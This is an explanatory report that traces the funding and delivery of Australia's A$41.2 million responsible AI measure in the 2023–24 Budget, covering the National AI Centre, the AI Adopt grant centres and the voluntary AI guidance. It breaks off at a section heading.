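# Australia's A$41.2 million Supporting Responsible AI measure in the 2023–24 Budget

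## What was announced in May 2023, and how to trace the A$41.2 million

In its Budget of 9 May 2023, the Australian Government set aside A$41.2 million to promote what it called responsible artificial intelligence (AI) in Australian business. Part of the money extended the National AI Centre, a government body that promotes responsible AI use in industry. The centre runs the Responsible AI Network, which links businesses with experts and guidance. The rest funded a new grant program, first called Responsible AI Adopt and later AI Adopt, for centres that help small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) use AI. The measure placed no legal duties on anyone who builds or uses AI. The government took up regulation separately, beginning with a discussion paper in June 2023. All amounts are in Australian dollars, and Australian financial years run from 1 July to 30 June.

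Anyone checking whether the government delivered the measure has to trace the money first, but the main Budget papers contain no entry for A$41.2 million. The sum is part of a larger package for quantum computing, AI and batteries, which the government funded by taking money from older programs, including an earlier AI plan.

### How a Budget measure and its offset work

A Budget measure is a named decision that changes spending or revenue. The government lists these decisions each year in Budget Paper No. 2. An entry usually has a text with the amounts promised and a table of how payments will change each year. The table covers the budget year and the three years after it (the forward estimates), and often the year about to end. An offset is money taken from existing programs to pay for a new measure.

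The amount in a measure's text can differ from the total in its table. In the 2023 edition of the Australian Government's *Budget Paper No. 2*, the text of one health measure lists $9.8 million for flood-affected communities, but its table shows nil in every year because the health department is paying from money it already has. A nearby measure provides $61.0 million for the medicines regulator. This spending is also offset, but the table adds up to the full $61.0 million because the government recorded the saving under a different measure. A headline amount therefore indicates how much the government intends to spend on a purpose, but is a poor guide to how much extra it is spending.

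More detail is in the portfolio budget statement, which breaks down a department's budget by program. It separates administered expenses, such as grants paid on the government's behalf, from departmental expenses, which are the department's own running costs.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the department) advises the industry minister and runs grant programs for business. CSIRO, the national science agency, does research and was the first host of the National AI Centre. In 2023, both were in the portfolio of Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science.

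### The 2021 AI Action Plan

The previous, Coalition government proposed the National AI Centre in *Australia's AI Action Plan*, which the Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources published in June 2021. The plan aimed to make Australia a global leader in "trusted, secure and responsible AI". It had four areas of work: business adoption, talent, national challenges, and responsible and inclusive AI. The centre came under business adoption, together with four AI and Digital Capability Centres. The Coalition was thus already using the language of responsibility that Labor used in 2023, and already treating AI mainly as a matter of industry policy.

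The plan had about $124 million. According to the technology news outlet InnovationAus, $54 million was for the National AI Centre and the four capability centres, nearly $25 million for graduate scholarships, and $45.7 million for two grant programs, one for regional projects and one for AI solutions to national problems. Melissa Price, then Minister for Science and Technology, said the capability centres would get $44 million, in a release now archived as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *$44 million to build AI and digital capability centres*. That leaves about $10 million of the $54 million for the National AI Centre.

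Price opened the National AI Centre in December 2021 inside Data61, CSIRO's data and digital arm. The centre was to coordinate Australia's AI expertise and connect smaller firms with talent, knowledge and tools, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*. The first director, Stela Solar, came from Microsoft, where she had led global sales and strategy for AI products.

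Most of the rest of the plan never started. In early 2022, the journalist Joseph Brookes reported in *Govt's 'AI Action Plan' is lacking action* that the department had more than $22 million to spend in the plan's first year and had allocated $7.13 million, all to CSIRO. (His article gives $44.79 million for the National AI Centre and $9 million for the capability centres, roughly the reverse of the split in the minister's release, which is the better authority.) The Australian Information Industry Association, a technology lobby group, complained that the delay was driving skilled people overseas. Its head of policy, Simon Bush, said, "Money announced last May still hasn't hit the street." The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2022) put final 2021–22 spending on the plan at $7.2 million, which confirmed the delay.

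After winning the May 2022 election, Labor reviewed each of the Coalition's spending commitments. InnovationAus reported that by then the department had opened the capability centres program and the regional grants to applicants but had not announced any recipients, and had not opened the $33.7 million national challenges program. The October 2022 Budget kept $113 million for the plan over four years while ministers reviewed it. Seven months later they ended the plan, though the National AI Centre and the graduate scholarships continued.

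### From $116.0 million down to $41.2 million

The $41.2 million figure comes from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the May 2023 Budget, which gives it as the combined cost of extending the National AI Centre, in support of the Responsible AI Network, and of the new Responsible AI Adopt Program. The summary does not give yearly amounts or show how the total is split between the two.

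The A$41.2 million is part of a measure called "Growing Australia's Critical Technologies Industries" on page 164 of Budget Paper No. 2, which has no measure titled "Supporting Responsible AI". The Australian Government promised $116.0 million for the measure over five years from 2022–23, including $101.2 million to help businesses take up quantum and AI technologies. The entry lists four activities under the $101.2 million: a challenge program, an extension of the National AI Centre, a quantum centre, and help for SMEs adopting AI. It doesn't give an amount for any of them, but the department's summary does, and the amounts add up to exactly $101.2 million.

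| Component | $ million |
|---|---|
| Critical Technologies Challenge Program, with a first focus on quantum computing | 40.2 |
| Australian Centre for Quantum Growth | 19.8 |
| National AI Centre extension and Responsible AI Adopt | 41.2 |
| *Quantum and AI together* | *101.2* |
| Powering Australia Industry Growth Centre, part of a battery manufacturing plan | 14.8 |
| **Whole measure** | **116.0** |

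The figures match to the first decimal place, which leaves little doubt that the $41.2 million is the AI share of this measure. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also named the critical technologies measure as the source of the funds when it called for applications to run the SME centres.

Press coverage sometimes combined the parts. SmartCompany (2023), a business news site, reported that the whole $101.2 million would help small businesses integrate quantum and AI. About three-fifths of the money went to the two quantum-focused programs and about two-fifths to AI, and the National AI Centre is not a small business subsidy.

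### Where the money came from

The government said it would fully offset the measure by redirecting funds from within the industry portfolio. The payments table shows more than a full offset, with payments by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources falling by a net A$14.6 million over the five years to 2026–27. The yearly changes, in millions of dollars, are −56.9 in 2022–23, −20.6 in 2023–24, 13.4 in 2024–25, 31.6 in 2025–26 and 17.9 in 2026–27. The department's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2023-24* (2023) gives more exact figures, which add up to −14.5; the difference is due to rounding.

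A negative number in this table is a fall in payments. The government promised $116.0 million of activity but planned to pay out $14.5 million less than it would have without the measure, so on these figures the measure was a small net saving. For both figures to be correct, the redirected money must have come to about $130.5 million, the sum of the two. This assumes that the whole $116.0 million falls within the department's payments for those five years, as the entry implies.

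The largest reduction, $56.9 million, falls in 2022–23, which had only seven weeks left on Budget night, and the increases come in the last three years. In effect, the government took back money the department had not managed to spend and promised new spending later.

All of this describes the whole measure, including quantum and batteries. The Budget papers have no separate offset for the AI part, so nobody can tell from them which cancelled programs funded the $41.2 million. The department's list of savings does not name the AI Action Plan, although it includes "reshaping funding from technology, space and industry programs". In a brief released with the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT* (2023), officials advising the prime minister wrote that the 2023–24 Budget had redirected the previous government's $124.2 million for AI to new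 measures. That is too sweeping, since some of the money had already been spent and the scholarships continued. But the brief does confirm that the $41.2 million was not an addition to what Australia had already planned to spend on AI.

### Three figures for AI, and the split behind them

Two other totals for AI circulated in 2023. Brookes's Budget-night report, *Govt backs quantum and AI industries with $101m*, gave nearly $76 million, and the prime minister's department gave $86.5 million. Both figures come from a single line in the portfolio budget statement. Its title was "Artificial Intelligence Action Plan" in October 2022 and "Artificial Intelligence Initiatives" in May 2023.

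| Year | October 2022 ($ million) | May 2023 ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 40.6 | 10.8 | −29.8 |
| 2023–24 | 42.3 | 20.5 | −21.8 |
| 2024–25 | 22.3 | 23.3 | +1.0 |
| 2025–26 | 8.1 | 19.5 | +11.4 |
| 2026–27 | not yet covered | 12.4 | |
| **Total** | **113.3** | **86.5** | |

The $86.5 million is the sum of all five years in the May 2023 column. The $75.7 million leaves out the $10.8 million for 2022–23, which was nearly over. Neither is an alternative estimate of the $41.2 million, because the line also includes older commitments.

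What those commitments were became clear in February 2024. In a brief for a Senate hearing, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) divided the $75.7 million as follows:

- $17 million for the AI Adopt Program
- $21.6 million to extend the National AI Centre
- $2.7 million of existing funding for the centre in 2023–24
- $34.5 million to continue graduate programs in AI and emerging technologies.

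The items add up to $75.8 million, with the difference again due to rounding. The published split of the measure gives two amounts against which to judge delivery, $21.6 million for the centre and $17 million in grants. Using this split is better than subtracting the $17 million from the $41.2 million, which gives $24.2 million, more than the department reported for the centre's extension.

The two amounts add up to $38.6 million, leaving $2.6 million of the $41.2 million unexplained. The difference is most likely running costs, because the AI line covers only administered expenses and the other parts of the measure have similar gaps. The lines for the challenge program come to $35.9 million against an announced $40.2 million, those for the quantum centre to $18.5 million against $19.8 million, and those for the battery-related centre to $14.0 million against $14.8 million. Alternatively,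 the gap may reflect the National AI Centre's existing funding of $2.7 million, since $75.7 million less the $34.5 million for graduates is exactly $41.2 million. If officials calculated the headline figure that way, a small part of the "new" program was money the centre already had.

A separate $39.9 million package in the 2024–25 Budget has added to the confusion. *Responsible AI gets $39.9 million in the federal budget* (Jones, 2024) mentioned it alongside the 2023 quantum and AI total, misquoted as $102.2 million. The later package was a new decision with its own contents, but it included $21.6 million over four years for a "reshaped" National AI Centre (iTnews, *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI*, 2024), the same amount as the 2023 extension. The government may have announced the same money twice, in which case adding $41.2 million to $39.9 million would double-count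 the centre's funding.

### Was the measure a cut?

On Budget night Brookes called the result an effective cut of around $30 million to AI, and wrote that the savings would help fund the quantum programs. He did not publish his calculation. The yearly figures are consistent with a cut of about that size, but the amount depends on the years compared. Planned AI spending fell by $39.2 million over the four years that both budgets cover. It fell by $26.8 million if 2026–27, which only the new budget covers, is included.

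Of the $39.2 million cut, $29.8 million came out of 2022–23, which was ending, so no firm could still have received that money. The other $9.4 million came out of the three years from July 2023, and the remaining money moved towards the later years. Governments on both sides of politics had spent less than they promised, but actual spending was set to rise, from $7.2 million in 2021–22 to $10.8 million in 2022–23 and a planned $20.5 million in 2023–24.

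It justified this as a matter of priorities. In a brief on the October 2022 savings, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2023) said the money would help pay for election commitments, including the $15 billion National Reconstruction Fund for industry, and for programs closer to the new government's aims. The same reasoning appears in the May 2023 summary, which refers to "realigned spending" and "high-scale and evidence-backed programs". Husic presented the quantum and AI package as a companion to the reconstruction fund and to the national quantum strategy he had released the week before.

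The $33.7 million challenge program had never opened, so it was a reasonable place to look for savings. The argument is weaker for the capability centres and the regional grants, where applicants were already waiting for a decision. Labor also kept $40.6 million for AI for that financial year in its October 2022 Budget and by May expected to spend about a quarter of it, so the Coalition was no longer solely responsible for the slow spending. Brookes reported that the year of limbo had frustrated parts of the technology sector.

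Industry was also divided over the old plan. Bush had welcomed the original $124 million as a start, but he wanted about twice as much and thought that supporting SMEs and regional firms would do little for the economy compared with commercialising research. The 2023 measure provided less money and kept the emphasis on SMEs.

The cut also affected programs unevenly. The three cancelled grant programs totalled $89.7 million, more than twice the AI share of the new measure. As SmartCompany pointed out, the new centres for SMEs closely resembled the old capability centres, but with $17 million instead of the $44 million the Coalition had earmarked. The National AI Centre, which had started with about $10 million, received another $21.6 million from the measure.

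## What the National AI Centre and the Responsible AI Network delivered

The National AI Centre received $21.6 million of the 2023 money, more than the AI Adopt Program did. Officials at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet came closest to specifying what the money was for in one line of a brief. They wrote that the Budget would keep the centre going and let it promote responsible use of AI by "developing governance and industry capabilities". Governance capability means a firm has rules, roles and checks for its use of AI, and industry capability means it has the knowledge and skills to use AI at all. The brief set no targets for the number of firms, courses or publications, so readers can check whether the centre did this kind of work, but not whether it did as much as the government paid for.

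### How the Responsible AI Network works

Husic launched the Responsible AI Network on 16 March 2023, nearly eight weeks before Budget night, so the measure's funding could only continue it.

The expertise comes from partner organisations. CSIRO's *Australia announces world first responsible AI Network to uplift industry* (2023) names nine initial "knowledge partners":

- three industry associations: the Australian Industry Group, the Australian Information Industry Association and the Tech Council of Australia
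- three research bodies: Data61, Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney
- Standards Australia, The Ethics Centre and CEDA, an economic policy think tank.

Members were to receive best-practice guidance, tools, learning modules and coaching from experts, under six headings: law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. Stela Solar, then the centre's director, explained the timing in *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve*, saying that international AI standards were coming and that she expected them to "catch the commercial sector by surprise".

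Joining the network took little effort. A copy of the centre's web form, *National Artificial Intelligence Centre*, includes a yes-or-no question about joining. A membership count would therefore measure sign-ups rather than changes in what firms do. No such count seems to be public, and CSIRO set no target for members or people trained when it launched the network.

It is also unclear whether the network still operates under its original name. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Budget Statements 2026-27* (2026) describes the centre's job as providing guidance to business and organisations, without mentioning the network. The guidance has continued, but there is little sign of the membership program.

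### AI Month, research reports and the Responsible AI Index

The centre's most visible activity in the first year of the new funding was AI Month, which ran until 15 December 2023. On the opening day, the Minister for Industry and Science's *AI Month to advance safe and responsible AI* (2023) put the number of planned events across the country at more than 50. Husic opened an exhibition on generative AI at Questacon, the national science museum in Canberra. He also used the occasion to announce an $18 million workplace safety research program run by Data61 and five universities, which was not part of the centre's work.

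The centre also published research. In June 2023 it released a guide, written with Gradient Institute, to putting Australia's AI Ethics Principles into practice (CSIRO, *New report to help business implement responsible AI*, 2023). It surveyed the country's AI industry in February and December 2023. *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2025) updated that work for the centre and CSIRO after the centre moved to the department.

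The Responsible AI Index comes closest to a measure of results. The research firm Fifth Quadrant runs the survey, which it developed with the technology entrepreneur Catriona Wallace, and the centre sponsors it. The first edition came out in 2021 with the insurer IAG and the telecommunications company Telstra among its partners, according to Gradient Institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched*.

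Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) is based on a 15-minute online survey that 418 people answered between 2 April and 5 May 2025. All of them had a say in AI strategy at an organisation with at least 20 employees that was using AI or introducing it. The questions covered 45 practices, such as checking training data for bias. Each practice earned two points if it was already in place, one if it was planned and none otherwise. Fifth Quadrant grouped the practices into five dimensions, scored each dimension out of 20 and added the scores to give a total out of 100.

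The average index score in 2025 was 43, down from 44 a year earlier among 413 executives, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024). In 2025, 12% of organisations scored 70 or more and were classed as "Leading", up four percentage points from 2024. Another 23% scored 50 to 69, 48% scored 25 to 49 and 17% scored less than 25. A third said they used the government's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, then seven months old. The law firm Maddocks highlighted the index's "saying-doing" gap, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance but only 29% had put responsible practices in place.

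These results are a weak test of the centre's work. The survey excluded firms with fewer than 20 staff, and 54% of respondents came from organisations with 250 or more, although much of the government's case for the 2023 measure concerned small business. The scoring also gives credit for plans, so an organisation that planned all 45 practices but had carried out none would score 50, enough to enter the second-highest group, "Implementing". Because there is no comparison with firms that never used the centre's material, a change in the average score would not show the centre's effect.

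Fifth Quadrant later turned the index into an online self-assessment, which nearly 250 organisations completed. Its *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports an average score of 44 and treats the match with the survey as a sign that the figure is about right for the country. That conclusion is too confident, because the participants chose themselves and their scores were spread very differently from those in the survey, with 31% in the lowest group and 21% in the highest. The detailed results are more useful. Just over half of participants had engaged their leadership on responsible AI, but only 20% had robust processes for noticing when a live system drifted in performance or caused unintended harm.

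### From ten guardrails to six practices

The National AI Centre's most substantial output is guidance. Its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, published on 5 September 2024, set out ten "guardrails", or practices for any organisation that develops or deploys AI. The standard had no legal force of its own. Its first nine guardrails closely matched the mandatory ones that the government proposed for high-risk AI that month. The tenth was to consult the people affected by an organisation's AI, whereas the tenth mandatory guardrail would have required conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets the rules.

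On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre published a simpler successor, *Guidance for AI adoption*, which has six practices instead of ten guardrails. The table paraphrases each guardrail and matches it to the practice closest in subject. The matches are approximate because the new headings are broader.

| 2024 guardrail | Nearest 2025 practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Set up and publish an accountability process, with an overall owner for AI, a strategy and training | Decide who is accountable |
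| 2. Identify and reduce risks through a regular process | Measure and manage risks |
| 3. Protect data and manage its quality and origin | No heading of its own |
| 4. Test systems before use and monitor them afterwards | Test and monitor |
| 5. Make sure people can control the system or step in | Maintain human control |
| 6. Tell users about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-made content | Share essential information |
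| 7. Let affected people challenge a use or outcome | No heading of its own |
| 8. Share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain | Share essential information |
| 9. Keep records that let outsiders assess compliance | No heading of its own |
| 10. Engage stakeholders, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness | Understand impacts and plan accordingly |

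The Department of Industry, Science and Resources attributed the change to requests from businesses for "clearer, simpler and more actionable advice". Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* adds that small and medium-sized firms in particular wanted practical help and were often improvising. The centre hired the institute in July 2025 to help write the new guidance, which was published about three months later.

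The centre also split the text into two versions. The foundations version is for organisations that are new to AI governance or use AI in low-risk ways. It starts each practice with a few "getting started" actions and leaves further steps for later. The other version is for governance professionals and technical experts. The Analysis & Policy Observatory, an online policy library, lists three documents issued with the two versions: a template for an AI policy, a screening tool and a template for a register of AI systems. The register template partly makes up for the removal of the heading on records.

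A small firm is more likely to read six practices than ten guardrails. But larger organisations could follow the guardrails to prepare for the proposed law, and the new practices no longer match that law point by point. Fifth Quadrant considers the new guidance more prescriptive, with more emphasis on reviewing systems once they are in use, which is where its own self-assessment found the weakest results.

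### A small firm's chatbot, step by step

If a furniture retailer with 20 staff wanted to buy a chatbot to answer customers' questions about delivery, returns and warranties, it would start with the foundations version of the guidance.

1. *Decide who is accountable.* The owner has to choose one person, perhaps the customer service manager, and give that person the authority to switch the chatbot off. The likely failure is that the firm assumes the vendor checks the answers while the vendor assumes the firm does. In the 2025 index only 25% of organisations had clearly designated roles for responsible AI.

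2. *Understand impacts and plan accordingly.* The firm decides which questions the chatbot may answer and who would suffer from a wrong answer. A mistake about opening hours costs a customer a trip, but a mistake about a warranty could cost hundreds of dollars. Firms are likely to go wrong here by counting only the staff time they save, and so giving a customer with a wrong answer no easy way to complain.

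3. *Measure and manage risks.* The manager lists what could go wrong, such as invented refund terms or the release of another customer's address, and picks a control for each. The chatbot might answer only from approved text and have no access to order records. It is tempting to rely on the vendor's accuracy figures instead. Assessing a vendor's performance claims was the least common practice in the index, at 21%.

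4. *Share essential information.* Customers need to know that they are dealing with software and what it cannot do for them. The firm chooses between a plain notice at the start of the chat and a line in its terms and conditions, which few people will read. Staff need the information too, or they will contradict what the chatbot has told a customer.

5. *Test and monitor.* The manager could take 50 real questions from old emails, write down the correct answers and set a pass mark before launch. The test is easy to run once and forget. If the retailer then shortens its returns period, or the vendor changes the underlying model, the chatbot may go on giving answers that nobody has checked.

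6. *Maintain human control.* The firm decides when the chatbot must pass a customer to a person: for a refund dispute, say, or whenever the customer asks. This fails if the handover leads to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

None of this needs specialist staff, and most of it would take only hours. The weakness is that the same manager would probably carry out all six steps in a firm this small, and no outside body checks the result.

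### The move from CSIRO to the department

A year after the measure, the government took the centre out of CSIRO. The Budget of May 2024 included $39.9 million for AI over five years from 2023–24, which Information Age, the news site of the Australian Computer Society, broke down as follows:

- $21.6 million for the National AI Centre and an AI advisory body, both inside the department
- $15.7 million over two years for policy work, including reviews of health, consumer and copyright law
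- $2.6 million over three years to respond to national security risks from AI.

The stated reason for the move was to bring AI policy, programs and outreach together. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* describes the centre as the government's future "flagship organisation" for engaging with industry on AI. The advisory body continued a group of 12 experts appointed earlier that year. Dudley-Nicholson's *Budget reveals plans to generate AI rules, restrictions* reported that its first job was to identify high-risk uses of AI and propose mandatory restrictions. The move therefore put the centre's voluntary advice in the same department as the government's work on binding rules.

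Industry bodies disagreed about the money. The Australian Information Industry Association, a founding partner of the network, called the sum "negligible" compared with other governments' spending and expressed "profound disappointment". The Australian Computer Society welcomed the package but wanted more. DIGI, which represents large technology companies including Google and Microsoft, welcomed the policy work. The package averaged about $8 million a year, and the centre had to share its part with the advisory body. That was enough for guidance, surveys and events, but not for direct help to many firms.

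### Which money paid for what

The $21.6 million for the centre in 2024 matches the 2023 extension and more likely replaced that money than added to it. CSIRO ran the centre for only about a year after the 2023 Budget, and the department had also listed $2.7 million of existing funding for that year. If that covered most of the centre's spending, almost all of the extension would have been left when the government moved the centre. Less than $21.6 million would have been left if CSIRO had spent much of the extension.

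This is an inference from matching figures, and some details do not fit. The 2024 sum also covers the advisory body. Budget papers quoted by SmartCompany spread it over four years from 2024–25, ending a year later than the 2023 measure. The department's summary spreads it over five years. The government may have stretched the old money over a longer period, or replaced part of it with new money. Until the department publishes the centre's spending by year, it would be unsafe to credit the centre with $43.2 million.

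The later budget papers are inconclusive. In May 2023 the department planned to spend $19.5 million on its "Artificial Intelligence Initiatives" line in 2025–26. By May 2026 it expected to spend $6.0 million. The difference may overstate any cut, because the line excludes running costs, and the centre's staff and rent may have been counted as running costs after the centre moved. The line also doesn't show the centre's spending separately.

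The dates at least narrow down which outputs the 2023 extension could have paid for.

| Output | Date | Link to the 2023 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Network | March 2023 | Launched before the measure |
| Guide to the AI Ethics Principles | June 2023 | Too early to owe much to it |
| AI Month and second industry survey | Late 2023 | Possible, though the centre also had existing funding |
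| Voluntary AI Safety Standard | September 2024 | Unclear, as it followed the 2024 package |
| Responsible AI Index 2025 | August 2025 | Unclear, and the index began without the centre |
| Guidance for AI Adoption | October 2025 | Unclear, as it followed the 2024 package |

The table lists no output that the 2023 money demonstrably paid for. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*, the government promised the Standard in its response to the 2023 consultation on AI regulation. That promise was not part of the Budget measure, so the Standard may also have a separate origin. The measure's most direct commitment was to continue the centre, which did continue.

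In 2026 the centre was still issuing guidance and commissioning a monthly survey of small and medium-sized businesses, according to the National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026). The May 2026 Budget contained no new measure in the centre's name. The department's newer AI funding goes to a separate body, the AI Safety Institute, which has $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. In July 2026 the government also announced an Office of AI to coordinate the national response to AI, according to The Citizen's *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026). The 2023 measure's funding period ends on 30 June 2027.

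## How the AI Adopt Program funded help for small businesses, and what it delivered

The AI Adopt Program's $17 million is easier to trace than the National AI Centre's money, because it went to outside organisations under separate grant agreements. The department publishes the amount and end date of each grant, but the government's public descriptions of the centres do not include the number of small firms they have helped.

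### From the Budget to the first grants

The program opened to applicants on 8 December 2023, seven months after the Budget. In *Supporting Australian businesses to adopt AI*, Husic offered funding for up to five centres. Applicants had until 29 January 2024, just over seven weeks that included Christmas and much of the summer holidays, to find partners and matching funds.

By then the program's name no longer included the word "Responsible", although traces of it remain in official records. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Grant Award View* (2024) for one of the centres has a reference number beginning "RAIA" and mentions "Responsible AI Sector Advancement Centres". It also lists the grant under "Artificial Intelligence Action Plan", the Coalition program that Labor had ended a year earlier.

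The department still needed legal authority to hand out the money, which a Budget announcement does not provide. Section 33 of the Industry Research and Development Act 1986 lets the minister create that authority by naming a program in a legislative instrument, which either house of Parliament can disallow. The government can then sign funding agreements under that program. The instrument must specify which of Parliament's constitutional powers it relies on.

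Husic signed the instrument on 16 May 2024, relying on the power over international and interstate trade. The Australian Government's *Industry Research and Development (AI Adopt Program) Instrument 2024* (2024) therefore limits the program to SMEs "that engage in international or interstate trade". A cheesemaker that supplies shops in another state would qualify, but a hairdresser with only local customers would not. The instrument sets no limit on staff or turnover. The program's stated purpose is to raise productivity by supporting "safe and responsible" adoption, so responsible use remained part of the program after the name changed.

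The centres also had to serve the priority sectors of the National Reconstruction Fund, such as medical science, agriculture and renewable energy. This excluded, at least formally, much of the small business economy, including retail and hospitality.

### The grant rules and the choice of winners

Each grant had to be between $3 million and $5 million and could cover at most half of a project's eligible costs. Applicants could not use other federal grants for the rest, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024). That money had to come from partners, state governments, customers or the applicants' own accounts.

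The department first checked whether applicants were eligible. An independent committee then scored each eligible proposal out of 100, considered its value for money and made recommendations to the minister, who made the final decision. The grant record for the manufacturing centre lists 22 May 2024 as the approval date, six days after Husic signed the instrument. He announced four winners on 28 May.

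The rules allowed the minister to fund four centres rather than five, with larger grants for each. With $17 million available, five centres could have received an average of only $3.4 million each, close to the minimum grant.

The amounts appear in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Senate Order 13 2025 calendar year* (2026), one of the contract lists that the Senate requires departments to publish. The four grants total $17.96 million in the list, which appears to exceed the whole program's budget because the amounts include the 10% goods and services tax (GST). Without GST, they total $16.32 million, which matches the $16.3 million reported in How's *AI adoption centres finally unveiled*.

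| Grant recipient | Name of centre | Main focus | Grant before GST ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Australia | ARM Hub AI Adopt Centre | Manufacturing and robotics | 5.00 |
| Redgrid Internet of Energy Enterprises | Australian Regional AI Network (ARAIN) | Regional firms, especially in farming, forestry, fisheries and renewables | 4.20 |
| Boab AI | SMEC AI | Medical science, agriculture, clean energy and enabling technologies | 3.98 |
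| elevenM Consulting | Safe AI Adoption Model (SAAM) | AI safety and governance | 3.14 |
| **Total** | | | **16.32** |

Because a grant can cover no more than half of eligible costs, $16.3 million in grants implies that the four centres together planned to spend at least $32.6 million. This figure does not show how much they have actually spent. About $0.7 million of the $17 million was left over, too little for a fifth centre.

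The agreements started between 19 and 28 June 2024, more than 13 months after the Budget, and run until 6 or 7 September 2027. That is a little over three years, although the program's public page describes the grants as lasting four. The program's funding covers four financial years, but the first was almost over when the agreements began.

### Four centres with different methods

The largest grant supports manufacturers. Digital Transformation Australia is the legal recipient, and the Advanced Robotics for Manufacturing (ARM) Hub, a robotics and AI organisation in Brisbane, coordinates the work. ARM Hub's release on the appointment listed more than 30 partners, including Microsoft, IBM, seven universities or university institutes and several regional manufacturing groups. The regional groups may matter most to small factories, which are more likely to belong to one than to deal with a robotics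 laboratory.

Boab AI, an investment firm, leads SMEC AI, with the Cremorne Digital Hub as a partner. *AI Adopt Centres*, on the government's business website, describes two free programs. The SME AI Adoption Centre helps firms use existing products through consultations, short courses and an online platform. The SME AI Studio works with firms to create new AI products.

Redgrid's centre, ARAIN, runs in-person education sessions across regional Australia and offers online learning and individual advice. The official grant description promised an innovation centre in Gippsland, Victoria, but the government's later descriptions of ARAIN mention the regional sessions and no Gippsland site.

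elevenM, a privacy and cybersecurity consultancy, runs SAAM with partners including the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Microsoft, KPMG and the software company Atlassian. SAAM offers free online tools and guidance for using AI safely. It is the centre most directly concerned with responsible AI, yet it received the smallest grant, about 19% of the total. The others also cover safety, but their main job is to get firms using AI.

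Two of the centres, SMEC AI and ARAIN, cover agriculture and renewable energy. No centre specialises in transport, defence or mineral processing, although all three are priorities of the National Reconstruction Fund.

### How a manufacturer would use the ARM Hub centre

For example, a firm with 30 staff might machine metal parts for customers in two states and want a camera system to spot faulty parts. It would qualify on both tests because it is a manufacturer and trades across a state border.

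The firm would contact the centre directly and start with a readiness assessment. For this project, the assessment would need to check whether the firm has usable photographs of good and faulty parts, and whether its machines record when each part was made. Many small factories would get stuck at this stage because they have not kept the records a camera system needs to learn to recognise faults.

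The next step is workshops that the centre describes as "co-design", meaning that the firm's own staff help plan the system. The inspectors on the factory floor know which scratches matter to a customer, which an outside engineer would have to guess.

The centre then offers "proof-of-value testing", a small trial before the firm commits to a full system. The machining firm might run the camera beside a human inspector for a month and compare the faults each one missed. If the camera did poorly, the firm would avoid buying equipment that did not work. Firms can also get training and a written plan for adopting AI.

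The free help does not include a working system. ARM Hub charges for a cloud service that combines a company's data on one platform and adds tailored AI tools and continuing support. It charges partly because the federal grant covers no more than half of the centre's costs. But the fee also gives ARM Hub a commercial interest in what the firms it advises do next, so a firm has good reason to get another quote before signing up.

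### What the centres have delivered

At least three of the four centres were still offering services in August 2026. In *Get hands-on support from an AI Adopt Centre*, a post for the National AI Centre, Haller (2026) described SMEC AI, ARM Hub and ARAIN and told firms to contact them directly, but left out SAAM without giving a reason.

The post may have left out SAAM because it was about hands-on support and SAAM is mainly an online hub, so the omission does not prove that SAAM had closed. The National AI Centre's *AI adopt centres*, an undated government page, lists all four centres. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Senate Order 13 financial year 2025-26* (2026) still includes elevenM's grant, with the same amount and end date as before. This confirms that the agreement was in force during the financial year, but not that a small business could get help from SAAM in August.

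elevenM also planned a specific product, software that would guide a small firm through an AI project from the first idea to testing and continuing oversight. Its grant description promised training, a helpdesk and a public report on how SMEs use AI as well. The government's later pages describe SAAM's tools and resources in general terms and do not mention the software, so they do not confirm that elevenM built it.

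The report does exist. The UTS Human Technology Institute's *Helping small and medium enterprises adopt AI effectively and responsibly* calls it *In Their Words* and dates it to February 2024, four months before elevenM's grant began, so either the date is wrong or the work predates the funding. Another SAAM output is better documented. The National AI Centre's *Recognising our contributors* credits SAAM with providing research, expertise and materials for the government's AI website, which any firm can use.

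Haller's post and the two government pages that describe the centres' services give no client numbers. They also do not report how many firms received advice, how many people finished a course or how many trials led to a system in daily use. The program's public page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adopt Program*, lists better skills, greater awareness and higher productivity as intended outcomes but sets no numerical targets for them.

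Grants can include targets of this kind. For example, the department's contract list includes a separate $2 million grant to ARM Hub, under the Industry Growth Program, for a network offering services to up to 1,880 SMEs and startups. The descriptions of the four AI Adopt grants contain no such number. They are also weak evidence of what each centre agreed to do, because each carries a note that the text was generated by AI.

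The separate grant makes it harder to tell which program produced a result. ARM Hub could help the same manufacturer under both, and a count of all its clients would overstate what AI Adopt paid for. ARM Hub's publicity is even less useful as evidence, because its advertised productivity gains of "up to 150%" describe at most the best case and don't show what a typical client gained.

The department could settle much of this by publishing how many different firms each centre helped, how many hours of advice it gave and what share of its clients were using AI six months later. It would also need to count firms that watched one webinar separately from those that completed a trial.

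### SMEC AI's telephone line

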